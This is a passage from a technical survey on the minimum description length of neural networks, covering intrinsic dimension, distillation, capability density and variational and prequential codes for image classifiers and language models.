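These tiny adjustments worked only with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for right answers. Training on worked solutions reached only 83% on GSM8K with 13 numbers. Morris and colleagues suggest that a network learning from solutions must also learn their wording, whereas a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt. They also suggest that the mathematical knowledge was already in the weights and that training mainly changed the style, such as by making answers longer. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many numbers as Llama models, perhaps because Qwen had been trained on similar problems. These results support the taxi driver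 explanation.

### Random subspaces from scratch

The same method does describe a whole network if θ₀ holds random starting weights, because the receiver can regenerate them from a seed. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method in this form. They trained a network with 199,210 weights to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, and 750 numbers were enough for 90% of full performance. Two seeds and those numbers take up 3.2 kilobytes, compared with 793 kilobytes for the original weights.

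They then repeated the experiment on 20 networks of the same general type. The number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33, and much of that variation may be noise. Since all the networks had to reach the same accuracy, this comes close to measuring code length at fixed loss, and the length stayed roughly flat as the networks grew. Bits per parameter fell steeply only because there were more parameters. Changing the design had a larger effect. A convolutional network, which is designed to reuse the same small filters across the whole image, needed only about 290 numbers.

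A random slice is a crude way to encode a network, so these figures may be well above the true minimum. In small artificial problems, *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) finds that pruned and retrained networks often reach a low loss with fewer nonzero weights than the number of dimensions a random slice needs, though the description of a pruned network must also include a mask showing which weights were kept.

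In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues applied the idea to language models and concluded that larger ones are more compressible. They trained GPT-2-style networks of 124 to 849 million parameters from random weights, allowing only low-rank changes whose entries came from a random subspace. They used the resulting code lengths to prove upper bounds on the loss on fresh text, similar to the later bound of Finzi and colleagues. With the training data fixed, a lower bound means a better combination of training loss and description length.

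Their evidence for the trend is weak. The best bound was 12.12 bits per token for the smallest network and 11.95 for one with 458 million parameters, but 12.10 and 12.01 for the two largest. The bounds on how often the network's top guess is wrong show no trend. The larger networks might have done better with more tuning, since only the smallest got a thorough search of training settings.

The more serious problem is that these short descriptions are of networks that had learned little. The compressed 124-million-parameter model had a loss of 10.53 bits per token on held-out text, compared with 4.35 for ordinary training and 15.62 for uniform guessing. It often wrote ungrammatical text.

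### How many dimensions the activations occupy

At each layer, a language model represents a token as a list of numbers whose length is the network's width. If all these lists lay in a flat space of k dimensions, one could replace every matrix that takes them as input with a matrix of rank at most k without changing any output. This works only if the space is flat. A curved k-dimensional space can extend through more than k dimensions, as a one-dimensional wire does when it is coiled, and the replacement matrices may then need a higher rank.

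Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, measured both kinds of dimension in Pythia models of 14 million to 12 billion parameters. For the flat kind, they counted the directions that account for 99% of the variation. For the curved kind, they compared each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors, r₁ and r₂. If the points fill a space of I dimensions evenly, then

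$$P\!\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1}\le\mu\right)=1-\mu^{-I}$$

so the higher the dimension, the closer the two distances tend to be.

The curved dimension stayed around 10 at every width, while the flat dimension grew in proportion to width and reached the thousands. If larger networks spread their activations over the same share of the available directions as small ones, reducing a matrix to a given relative rank loses about as much in both. That may be one reason larger models don't factorize more easily.

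Other measurements agree that the curved dimension is low, but not on its exact value or trend:

- *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) finds peaks of 19 to 22 in six models with widths from 768 to 2,048.
- *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) finds 5 to 38 for widths up to 4,096, regardless of size. Among Llama models, those with better scores tended to have lower dimensions in the last layer.
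- *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks* (2024) finds a slight rise, from 15.6 with a 410-million-parameter model to 20.0 with one of 12.8 billion.

A wider network uses a smaller share of its width only because the width grows while the intrinsic dimension stays the same. A low dimension also doesn't imply a short description, because a ten-dimensional surface can fold in ways that take billions of numbers to specify.

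A lower-dimensional representation isn't necessarily more systematic either. Lee and colleagues also generated sentences from an artificial grammar and varied how freely the words could combine. Trained models had a higher curved dimension when the words combined more freely, which Lee and colleagues count as more compositional. They suggest that a good enough model recovers the degrees of freedom in its input. If so, larger models should settle at the same dimension rather than a lower one.

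### Effective dimensionality and the width of a network

An older result comes closer to the prediction. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, measured how many directions in the space of weights the training data pin down. They used the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues λ_i measure how sharply the loss curves in different directions. The effective dimensionality is

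$$N_{\mathrm{eff}}=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+z}$$

where z is a positive constant. A direction counts as about one if its curvature is far above z and as about zero if it is far below. By Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's argument about flatness, fewer sharp directions suggest a shorter description.

Maddox and colleagues trained versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, at different widths on small photographs in 100 classes. Once the networks were wide enough to bring the training loss close to zero, further widening reduced both the effective dimensionality and the loss on new images. They interpreted this as better compression of the data at the same fidelity. However, wide but shallow networks fitted the training images but had a high effective dimensionality and did poorly on new images.

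The measure depends on the network's parameterization. In many networks, doubling the weights into a hidden unit and halving those out of it leaves every prediction the same but changes the curvature. Maddox and colleagues therefore compared only networks with the same parameterization.

Urdshals and colleagues argue that the theoretical case for using the Hessian this way is still weak. If the loss depends on a weight w as w⁴, its curvature at the minimum is zero, so the formula counts the weight as unconstrained even though the data constrain it. They replace effective dimensionality with the local learning coefficient, which handles such cases. They also consider it unclear how the effective dimension of a pretrained network relates to the intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning it.

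The ResNet result may not apply to language models. The effective dimensionality fell in ResNets whose training loss was close to zero, but language models are usually trained on each passage about once, and their training loss never gets that low.

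## Distillation: whether a small network can hold what a large one learned

Pruning, quantization and factorization all compress a network's trained weights. Distillation instead trains a new network, called the student, to imitate the outputs of the original, called the teacher, usually without reusing the teacher's weights. If a student with a tenth of the parameters behaves like its teacher, then that many parameters are enough to produce that behavior.

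### Learning from probabilities or from samples

In ordinary training, a language model sees only the one token that came next in the text. In the original form of distillation, the student sees the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Its loss at each position is

$$-\sum_a p_T(a)\,\log p_S(a)$$

where p_T(a) and p_S(a) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token a. After "She poured the tea into the", a text might continue with "cup", while the teacher might give "cup" 60%, "mug" 20% and "pot" 5%. The student therefore learns more from each position.

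The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Any excess over that minimum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the extra code length, in nats per token, needed to compress the teacher's text with the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's own.

The student can also train on text that the teacher generated. Each token is then a single draw from the teacher's probabilities, so the student needs more text to learn the same thing. However, this method works even when the probabilities are unavailable.

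### Behavior or weights

Pruning and rounding give an upper bound on the bits needed to specify a network's particular weights, at least roughly. A student trained from scratch has weights unrelated to its teacher's, so its size bounds the shortest description of what the teacher does:

$$K(\text{teacher's behavior, within a tolerance})\le L(\text{student})+\text{constant}$$

Suppose someone has memorized all 810,000 products of two three-digit numbers. A pupil who hears enough of the answers might work out long multiplication and write the procedure on a card. The card shows that the products have a short description, but the first person still remembers them as 810,000 separate entries.

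A good small student is therefore weak evidence for the prediction, which concerns how compactly the larger network stores its knowledge. A poor student doesn't refute the prediction either, because a compact solution may exist that training failed to find. (A receiver could also rebuild a student from the samples it trained on, but the experiments below count its parameters.)

The tolerance matters too, because a student that matches its teacher's loss may still disagree with it about many passages.

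### A formula for the student's loss

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on a few billion to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teachers' probabilities, on text that the teachers had not seen. In some experiments the teacher stayed fixed while the student's size and data varied, and in others the student stayed fixed while the teacher varied. A fit to 697 runs gave

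$$L_S=L_T+\frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\Big(\frac{L_T}{d_1\tilde L_S}\Big)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1f_1}\left(\frac{A'}{N_S^{\alpha'}}+\frac{B'}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

L_S is the loss of a student with N_S parameters trained on D_S tokens, and L_T is the teacher's loss. L̃_S is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The other symbols are fitted constants. A better teacher lowers the first term but raises the second, which is the amount by which the student's loss exceeds the teacher's.

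The table applies their constants to two students. Losses are in nats per token.

| Teacher's loss | Student with 198 million parameters, 128 billion tokens | Student with 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 2.61 | 2.60 |
| 2.4 | 2.48 | 2.42 |
| 2.2 | 2.45 | 2.32 |
| 2.0 | 2.47 | 2.28 |
| 1.9 | 2.48 | 2.26 |
| No teacher | 2.48 | 2.37 |

The larger student has had little training for its size and gains from every improvement in the teacher. The small student has had a lot of training for its size and does best with a middling teacher. Its predicted losses under the four strongest teachers differ by only about 1%, roughly the formula's typical error, but Busbridge and colleagues also measured students getting worse under stronger teachers. The formula can't describe students that beat weak teachers, as some did, because its second term is always positive.

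The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss. A large teacher with little training and a small one with a lot produced equally good students if the teachers' losses were equal. This counts against the prediction, because if larger networks reached a given loss through simpler, more rule-like behavior, they should be easier for small students to learn from than smaller teachers with the same loss. But the student's loss measures only indirectly how well it imitates the teacher, so a slight advantage for larger teachers could have gone unnoticed.

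### When distillation beats ordinary training

Distillation gives a better student than ordinary training when a suitable teacher already exists and the student's training budget is below a threshold that rises with the student's size. Above that threshold, ordinary training does as well. If the budget must also cover training the teacher, and the teacher has no other use, ordinary training is better.

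With unlimited data, a student of a given size reaches the same lowest loss with or without a teacher. Distillation helps a small network learn faster, but it doesn't seem to increase what the network can hold.

That lets us estimate how small a student could be in principle. Busbridge and colleagues' formula for ordinary training predicts that a network of about 200 million parameters, trained on unlimited data, would match a compute-optimal network of 1 billion, and that one of about 1.6 billion would match a compute-optimal network of 7.75 billion. Both are about a fifth of the size of the network they match, so the number of parameters needed grows almost in proportion to the teacher's size. Unlimited data is a big extrapolation, and heavily trained weights may each need more bits, as the quantization experiments suggest. But the estimate shows no tendency for larger networks' behavior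 to fit into a smaller share of their size.

*Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2025) found a similar proportion in experiments on models below 3 billion parameters, where the size of the best teacher grew linearly with the size of the student. Busbridge and colleagues regard this as the special case in which every teacher has had compute-optimal training.

### Why a stronger teacher can give a worse student

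The decline under stronger teachers is called the capacity gap. The obvious explanation is that the student is too small to represent what the teacher does. Busbridge and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple mathematical setting, where the target is a sum of basic patterns. The teacher can use the first m patterns and the student the first n, and the overall size of the coefficients is limited.

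In an invented example, the target is a sum of 64 patterns, each with a coefficient of 1, and the squares of a network's coefficients may add up to at most 16. A teacher that can represent only 16 patterns learns them perfectly but misses the other 48, for an error of √48, or 6.9. A teacher that can represent all 64 must shrink each coefficient to 0.5, which lowers its error to 4.0. A student that can represent only 16 patterns copies coefficients of 1 from the weaker teacher but 0.5 from the stronger one, so its error rises from 6.9 to 7.2. The stronger teacher is worse for the student because it fits those 16 patterns less accurately in order to fit 48 that the student can't represent.

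It is unclear how far this applies to language models, because a better language model is usually better at both easy and hard text, whereas the teacher in the proof gets worse at the easy patterns.

Their experiment with small networks is a little closer to practice. The task mixed easy cases, where the answer was a marked position in a list, with harder ones, where the network had to find another entry with the same value as the marked one. A student of intermediate width first improved as the teacher grew and then got worse. It also got worse when the teacher stayed the same size but was trained on more data, so the difference in size can't be the whole explanation.

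In language models, the divergence between student and teacher grew with the teacher's size. For students of 198 million parameters, the divergence was greatest where the teacher was most confident. Perhaps a large teacher is often confident because it has stored a particular fact that the student lacks the capacity to store, but we can't tell from this measurement what the difficult passages contain.

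Alternatively, the student may be able to represent a better solution that training doesn't find. Busbridge and colleagues cite earlier work that narrowed the gap by stopping the teacher's training early, or by first distilling the teacher into networks of intermediate size. Neither method makes the final student larger, so at least part of the gap in those experiments came from the difficulty of learning.

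#### Reasoning traces

A similar problem arises when students learn from reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before its answer. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that models of up to 3 billion parameters did not consistently benefit from long traces or from larger teachers. Training on a mix of long and short traces, or of traces from larger and smaller teachers, worked better than training on either kind alone. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites work in which even a small amount of long-trace data sharply reduced small students' performance.

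A small network's inability to carry out long reasoning may explain some of these failures, but not all of them, because the mixture helped students of the same size learn some of the reasoning they had failed to learn from long traces. A student may also learn poorly because the teacher's style is unfamiliar, even if the reasoning is simple enough. *Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports that traces from DeepSeek's R1 made better training material than traces from QwQ, an Alibaba model, and that Alibaba's own Qwen models learned more from QwQ's traces than Llama models did.

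### Eight networks in one

The clearest example of behavior that can be described more briefly than the weights producing it comes from an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are combined. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained eight networks of 300 million parameters on the same 200 million tokens of web text, with different random starting weights and data orders. Averaging the networks' logits gave a loss of 3.32, compared with 3.57 for the best single network of that size.

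They then had the ensemble generate new text and trained a new 300-million-parameter network on a mixture of this and the original text. Its loss was 3.36, so it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage with an eighth of the parameters. The ensemble's eight networks were trained separately and must have learned many of the same things, so the student's success doesn't mean that the ensemble stored its knowledge compactly.

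Kim and colleagues estimate that the loss of a single network trained directly on that text with their best settings would approach 3.43 as the number of parameters grew without limit. The student's loss was also lower than this limit. By their estimate, then, a change in training lowered the loss further than any increase in size could, which makes size look less important for finding short descriptions.

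A student also clearly outperformed its teacher when the teacher was a single network of the same size and design. Ordinary training had therefore not found the best solution that 300 million parameters can hold, so the size of a network trained this way may be a loose upper bound on the length of the description it needs.

These networks had less than one token of original text per parameter and saw each token many times, so they were limited by data rather than capacity. In Busbridge and colleagues' experiments, where most students saw each passage once, learning from a teacher didn't lower the best loss a student could eventually reach. If the networks in an ensemble had used their full capacity, it might be much harder to distill the ensemble into a single network of the same size.

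### Fewer parameters for the same score

Small models have also improved without any particular teacher. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measure the improvement with a ratio called capability density:

$$\text{density}=\frac{\text{parameters a reference model would need for the same score}}{\text{actual parameters}}$$

"Densing Law of LLMs" defines a model's density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by the number it actually has. The paper estimates the first number by training small reference models of 5 to 828 million parameters and fitting their loss on benchmark answers as a function of size and data. It then uses stronger public models to convert losses into scores. Across 29 base models and five benchmarks of knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months.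 MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released about four months after Mistral 7B, matched its performance with 35% of the parameters.

If weights need the same number of bits in old and new models, the description of a network with a given score is getting shorter very quickly. But density also rises when developers train small models on more data. The reference model always gets 1 trillion training tokens, so training a small model on 10 trillion raises its density without any new way of representing knowledge. The extra tokens may also use spare capacity in the weights. In the pruning experiments, Llama 3 8B lost more performance than Llama 2 7B when half its weights were removed, so newer models may need more bits per parameter, which would offset part of the saving in parameters.

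The benchmarks may also cover too little of what a model knows. A developer can improve scores in mathematics and programming with better training data for those subjects, while the model learns no more about anything else.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested this with 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity, excluding questions whose answers a model could work out by a rule. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, larger models scored higher. Among models of the same size, scores rose with release date by only 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, whereas the density law would imply a rise of 1.3 points a month.

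The contrast with other benchmarks is large. The table gives the monthly rise at a fixed number of parameters, based on developers' published scores.

| Benchmark | Rise per month (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder academic questions) | 0.82 |
| MMLU (academic questions) | 0.58 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.03 |

The SimpleQA figure is based on only ten models. Li's questions may also exaggerate how much size matters, because Li dropped any question that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right. A model that declines to answer when unsure scores no better than one that guesses wrongly, so if models have become more cautious, their scores could understate how much their knowledge has grown. But a tenfold shortfall from the predicted rise is hard to explain by these problems alone.

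Li concludes that skills such as reasoning have become more compact while facts have not. The evidence is stronger for the claim about facts. If skills once took up much of a network and now take up less, the freed space should hold more facts, yet factual scores stayed flat. Skills may always have taken up little space, in which case the gains in reasoning came mostly from better training. The falling parameter count for a given score is therefore good evidence that many skills fit into small networks, but poor evidence that the internal descriptions of networks are generally getting shorter.

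### What students lose

*UniComp* compared distillation with pruning and quantization on the same original models. Its students are a hybrid of pruning and distillation because they began with weights derived from their teachers, which reduces the training they need. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B as percentages of the original model's score. The mask formula in the pruning section gives the size of the pruned network.

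| Version | Size | Knowledge | Reasoning | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights (GPTQ) | 5.4 gigabytes | 99.9% | 81% | 89% |
| Half the weights removed (SparseGPT) | 8.4 gigabytes | 86% | 48% | 88% |
| Student with fewer layers | 8.5 gigabytes | 92% | 47% | 49% |
| Student with narrower layers | 8.5 gigabytes | 95% | 61% | 45% |

At about the same size, the students kept more knowledge than the pruned network but were much worse at following instructions. Rounding to 4 bits gave the best results in the smallest file. The students could probably be rounded too, so the comparison doesn't show the shortest description that distillation can achieve. It also doesn't show how the losses change with the teacher's size, because *UniComp* varied model size only for pruning and quantization.

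On these tests, students lost reasoning first and kept most of their knowledge. A student derived from Qwen2.5 7B also kept more knowledge than reasoning, with 92% of the original model's knowledge score and 57% of its reasoning score. This seems to contradict Li's finding that facts are what won't fit into fewer parameters.

The two results mostly concern different kinds of knowledge. The knowledge tests in *UniComp* are multiple-choice questions on school subjects and common sense. Wang and Bagci found that the ability to choose an answer from a list survives damage longest and that facts with rare answers are lost first, so these tests would miss much of the loss. Li tests obscure facts without offering a list of answers. If students follow the same trend as other models, halving the number of parameters lowers the score by about 4.5 percentage points across Li's whole set of questions,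 and by about 9 in the middle tier, where size matters most.

Lost reasoning ability may also be easier to recover than lost facts. Reasoning scores for networks of a fixed size have risen quickly, so a small student's poor score is probably due in part to its training. Recall of obscure facts at a fixed size has barely improved in almost three years, so facts are the most likely permanent loss when a small network replaces a large one.

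## Variational and prequential codes for small image classifiers

A student's parameter count does not measure how many bits each parameter needs, and rounding uses nearly the same number of bits for all of them. A variational code instead sets each weight's precision during training.

Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, worked out such a code for neural networks. They treated each weight as a bell curve instead of a single number. Before training, the sender and the receiver agree on a prior P, a distribution of likely values for the weight. After training, the sender has a usually narrower distribution Q, the posterior, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A wide Q means that the network works about equally well with any value in a wide range. If P has mean 0 and variance 1, the weight costs

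$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\log_2\frac{1}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+\mu^2-1}{2\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

A weight with μ = 0 and σ = 0.1 takes about 2.6 bits. With σ = 0.01 it takes about 5.9 bits, because ten times the precision requires log₂ 10, or about 3.3, more bits. A weight with μ = 0 and σ = 1 takes no bits, since the sender has learned nothing about it from the data. Unusual values take more bits, so moving the mean to 2 with σ = 0.1 raises the total from 2.6 to 5.5 bits.

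The full code length adds the expected cost of the labels y, given the inputs x, when the weights w are drawn from Q:

$$L_{\mathrm{var}}=\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\Big[-\sum_i\log_2 p(y_i\mid x_i,w)\Big]$$

Training a variational code minimizes the total number of bits needed to send the weights and the labels. Widening a weight's distribution means it takes fewer bits to send but makes the predictions noisier, so only weights whose exact values matter to the predictions end up precise.

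### Getting the random bits back

To run the network, the receiver needs a specific value for the weight, so the sender draws one from Q, which is centred at 0 with a spread of 0.1. Sending that value to the nearest 0.001 with a code based on P takes about 11.3 bits on average. The figure of 2.6 bits is lower because it subtracts the random bits used to draw the value, which the receiver can recover. *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) traces this reasoning, known as the bits-back argument, to a 1990 scheme by Chris Wallace.

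Picking a number from Q uses up about 8.7 random bits. Instead of flipping coins, the sender can take those bits from some other message that also has to reach the receiver. The receiver then

1. decodes the weights, using P;
2. decodes the labels, using the weights;
3. runs the sender's training algorithm on the completed data, which recovers Q;
4. works out from Q and the weights which random bits the sender used.

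The receiver also recovers 8.7 bits of the other message, so the weight takes a net 11.3 − 8.7 = 2.6 bits to send. Sending the weight at higher precision raises both numbers equally, so the difference stays the same.

Honkela and Valpola also give the price of a badly chosen Q:

$$L_{\mathrm{var}}=L_{\mathrm{Bayes}}+\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\text{exact posterior})$$

L_Bayes is the code length from averaging the predictions of all possible weight settings, weighted by the prior. Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a realistic network, so Q is usually a product of independent Gaussians, one per weight. The variational code gets longer as Q's fit to the posterior gets worse.

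Hinton and van Camp tested their method on 105 molecules, using a network with 521 weights to predict how effective each molecule was. On new molecules, its squared error was 0.286 times that of always guessing the average. The ratio was 0.967 when the same network was trained without counting the description length of its weights. But they had to count only 5% of that length at first and raise the share gradually. When they counted all of it from the start, training quickly produced a network that always guessed the average, and this network had the shortest total description they found. They called this result "a serious embarrassment" for either the MDL principle or their way of describing weights.

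### Blier and Ollivier's comparison

Hinton and van Camp's calculation was exact only for networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs. *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (2011) extended variational training to most kinds of network, which let Blier and Ollivier compare the variational code with other codes on MNIST and CIFAR10. Alice again has to send Bob the labels of images he already has. Code lengths are in kilobits.

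| Code | MNIST length | MNIST test accuracy | CIFAR10 length | CIFAR10 test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels without a model | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Two-part, 32-bit weights | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Two-part, compressed network | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Two-part, random subspace | over 9.3 | 90% | over 93 | 70% |
| Variational | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
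| Prequential | 4.1 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |
| Prequential with switching | 4.05 | 99.5% | 34.6 | 93.3% |

The two-part figures cover only the network, so the true totals are higher. (Blier and Ollivier also give less favorable variational results in the same paper: 24.1 kilobits and 95.5% for MNIST, and 61.6% accuracy for CIFAR10.)

The variational code compressed the real labels but not random ones. Ordinary training can make a network memorize random labels for MNIST, but with variational training on random labels, the code length settled at the length needed to send them without a model, and the weights held no information. With the real labels, about half of the description was in the weights.

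However, the best variational codes came from small convolutional networks with 6 filters in the first layer and 16 in the second. The CIFAR10 version has about 62,000 weights, judging by its layer sizes, compared with roughly 15 million in networks that exceed 90% accuracy. The small networks were much less accurate on CIFAR10, though part of the gap arose because Blier and Ollivier tested them with weights drawn at random from Q instead of Q's means. At face value, the result contradicts the prediction that capable networks have shorter descriptions.

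### The prequential code

In a prequential code, Alice never sends any weights. She and Bob start with the same untrained network, the same training program and the same random seed. For CIFAR10, Alice sends the first 10 labels without a model, which takes 33 bits. Both of them train the network on those 10 examples, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next 10 labels. They retrain on all 20, she sends the next 20, and the blocks go on doubling until Bob has all 50,000. If t_s is the number of labels sent before block s, and θ_s stands for the weights after training on them, the code length for K classes is

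$$L_{\mathrm{preq}}=t_1\log_2 K+\sum_{s\ge 1}-\log_2 p_{\theta_s}\big(y_{t_s+1},\dots,y_{t_{s+1}}\mid x_{t_s+1},\dots,x_{t_{s+1}}\big)$$

The prequential code length is the area under the curve of the loss on each new block, plotted against the number of labels already sent. If a network learns from few examples, its curve drops early and its code is short. The description length of the network itself is this code length minus the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the final network.

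Theory gave no obvious reason to expect such a large advantage. Under classical assumptions, the two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes all approach the same length, nH + (d/2) log₂ n, where n is the number of labels, H is the minimum number of bits needed per label, and d is the number of model parameters. For 50,000 labels and 15 million weights, the second term alone would be about 117 megabits, over 2,500 times the length that Blier and Ollivier measured for the whole prequential code.

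The assumptions fail because the labels don't determine most of the weights in a large network. A two-part code has to specify those weights anyway, and a variational code with a badly fitting Q uses bits on some of them. The prequential code uses no bits on them, because Bob's training program produces them.

The code length also excludes everything else in the training program. The shortest CIFAR10 code came from a 13-layer VGG convolutional network trained partly on altered copies of the images. The same network had a longer code without those copies and without batch normalization, a step that stabilizes training. The copies build in human knowledge, such as that a slightly altered picture of a horse still shows a horse, and Alice doesn't have to send that knowledge. So the figure of 45.3 kilobits assumes that the receiver already has the images and a good method for learning from them.

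Large networks predict the first labels poorly under this code. On CIFAR10, the VGG network predicted worse than uniform guessing for about the first 1,000 labels, and it took 5,000 labels to make up the lost bits. Alice can avoid this by switching between networks from block to block, and telling Bob which one she used adds a negligible number of bits. Switching cut the code to 34.6 kilobits. Using one VGG network but choosing how long to train it for each block gave 34.9 kilobits.

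### Are small networks simpler?

Small networks may have shorter variational codes because they really are the simpler account of the labels, or because the variational approximation is poor for large networks. The prequential results support the second explanation. Blier and Ollivier also tried small networks with the prequential code, but the VGG network gave a shorter code on CIFAR10, and an 8-layer convolutional network gave a shorter one on MNIST. The total description from a large network was about half as long as the best variational one from a small network. The long variational codes of large networks are therefore only loose upper bounds.

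Blier and Ollivier leave open why the variational code is longer than the prequential one. Training may fail to find the best Q, or independent Gaussians may poorly fit the exact posterior, which can stretch along curved regions of equally good weights. The exact Bayesian code could also be longer than the prequential one, in which case a better approximation would not close the whole gap. They doubt that the prior is the cause, because several priors gave similar results.

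The first explanation does hold when labels are scarce, as the VGG network's slow start shows. If Alice had only 1,000 labels to send, she would do better without the network.

The prequential results also do not show that size itself shortens descriptions, because the networks differed in design as well as size. One had a single hidden layer of 5,000 units, which gives it about 15 million weights on CIFAR10 images, roughly as many as a VGG network. It did worse than uniform guessing for the first 10,000 labels. The reuse of filters in convolutional layers probably mattered more than the number of weights.

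### Storing a network at close to the variational cost

The bits-back saving is only available to a receiver who also gets the training labels and repeats the training, so it doesn't help someone who just wants to store a network. *Minimal Random Code Learning* (Havasi, Peharz and Hernández-Lobato, 2018) gives a way to encode the network alone in nearly the same number of bits.

Suppose the divergence between Q and P for a block of weights is 16 bits. The sender and the receiver use a shared random seed to generate the same list of 2¹⁶, or 65,536, candidate settings from P. The sender picks one at random, favoring those that are much more probable under Q than under P, and transmits its position in the list using 16 bits. The list would be impossibly long for a whole network, so the method splits the weights into small blocks. After fixing each block, it continues training the remaining ones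 so that they can make up for an unlucky pick.

| Network | Version | Size | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 (MNIST) | Original | 1,720 kilobytes | 0.7% |
| LeNet-5 (MNIST) | Lowest error | 3.03 kilobytes | 0.69% |
| LeNet-5 (MNIST) | Smallest | 1.52 kilobytes | 0.96% |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR10) | Original | 60,000 kilobytes | 6.5% |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR10) | Lowest error | 384 kilobytes | 6.57% |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR10) | Smallest | 135 kilobytes | 10.0% |

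The MNIST result is further evidence that Blier and Ollivier's variational codes were longer than necessary. The smallest LeNet-5 takes 12.2 kilobits. If it errs as often on the training images as on the test images, a plain list of corrections adds about 6.5 kilobits, for a total under 19 kilobits, compared with 22.2 for Blier and Ollivier's much smaller network. Part of the saving comes from forcing random groups of weights to share one value, so the large network has far fewer free values than weights.

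On CIFAR10, the method's smallest VGG-16 still takes 1,080 kilobits, over six times as many as the plain list of labels. The prequential code is far shorter, but a receiver needs the training images to rebuild a network from it, whereas Havasi and colleagues' file works without them. Havasi and colleagues also started the VGG-16 with weights from ordinary training, so their result doesn't show that variational training could find a compact large network by itself.

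### Code lengths for probes

The variational and prequential codes agree in Voita and Titov (2020), *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. A probe is a small network that learns to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the internal representations of a larger network. Voita and Titov probed ELMo, an early language model, for real part-of-speech labels and for random tags, with each word in the vocabulary keeping the same random tag in every sentence. The table lists the figure for real labels first and gives code lengths in kilobits.

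| Layer of ELMo | Accuracy | Variational code | Prequential code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (single words) | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

The variational code was slightly shorter than the prequential one in every case. Voita and Titov suggest that Blier and Ollivier found a gap between the two codes because of the particular variational method they used. Voita and Titov's method uses priors that encourage removing whole units from the network. A probe for the real labels at layer 1 began with two hidden layers of 1,000 units and ended with 55 and 35, while the probe for the random labels kept 272 and 260.

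They also repeated the measurement with ten probe designs, whose hidden layers had from 50 to 1,000 units, and reported that code lengths were stable across the designs while accuracies varied. But ELMo stayed the same size throughout, so these results can't show whether larger language models have representations that are easier to describe.

At layer 0, the probe predicted the random tags more accurately than the real ones, but the description of the random tags was over 60% longer. A measure of systematicity should distinguish a regular pattern from a memorized list, and here code length did so while accuracy ranked the two in the wrong order.

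### Short descriptions that training doesn't find

In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw and colleagues prove that, in the limit of large networks, there is a practical code for transformers that can capture every regularity in the data. As a transformer gets more layers and can take longer inputs, the shortest total code for any dataset comes within a constant of the best possible two-part code.

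In the proof, most of the transformer acts as an interpreter for a simple computer, and the program it runs is stored in a row of extra input vectors. All layers share the same weights, so adding layers doesn't lengthen the description. Unused positions in the row have a posterior equal to their prior, so they add no bits, like the weight with σ = 1. A 500-bit program therefore takes 500 bits plus a constant to encode, however large the transformer is. Since a larger transformer can also run programs that a smaller one can't, the guaranteed code length for a given dataset never rises with size and may fall.

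This is the best theoretical support for the prediction so far, but it concerns the shortest description a transformer could have. If the layers don't share weights, as in most transformers, and the code doesn't adapt to the length of the program, the guaranteed bound grows with the size of the network.

Shaw and colleagues then tested whether training finds the short descriptions. The task was to determine whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. They trained a 42-layer transformer on 100,000 strings of up to 20 digits, using a variational code with a flexible prior made of several bell curves. For comparison, they set the weights of a second copy by hand so that it carried out a simple counting procedure, and calculated its code length the same way.

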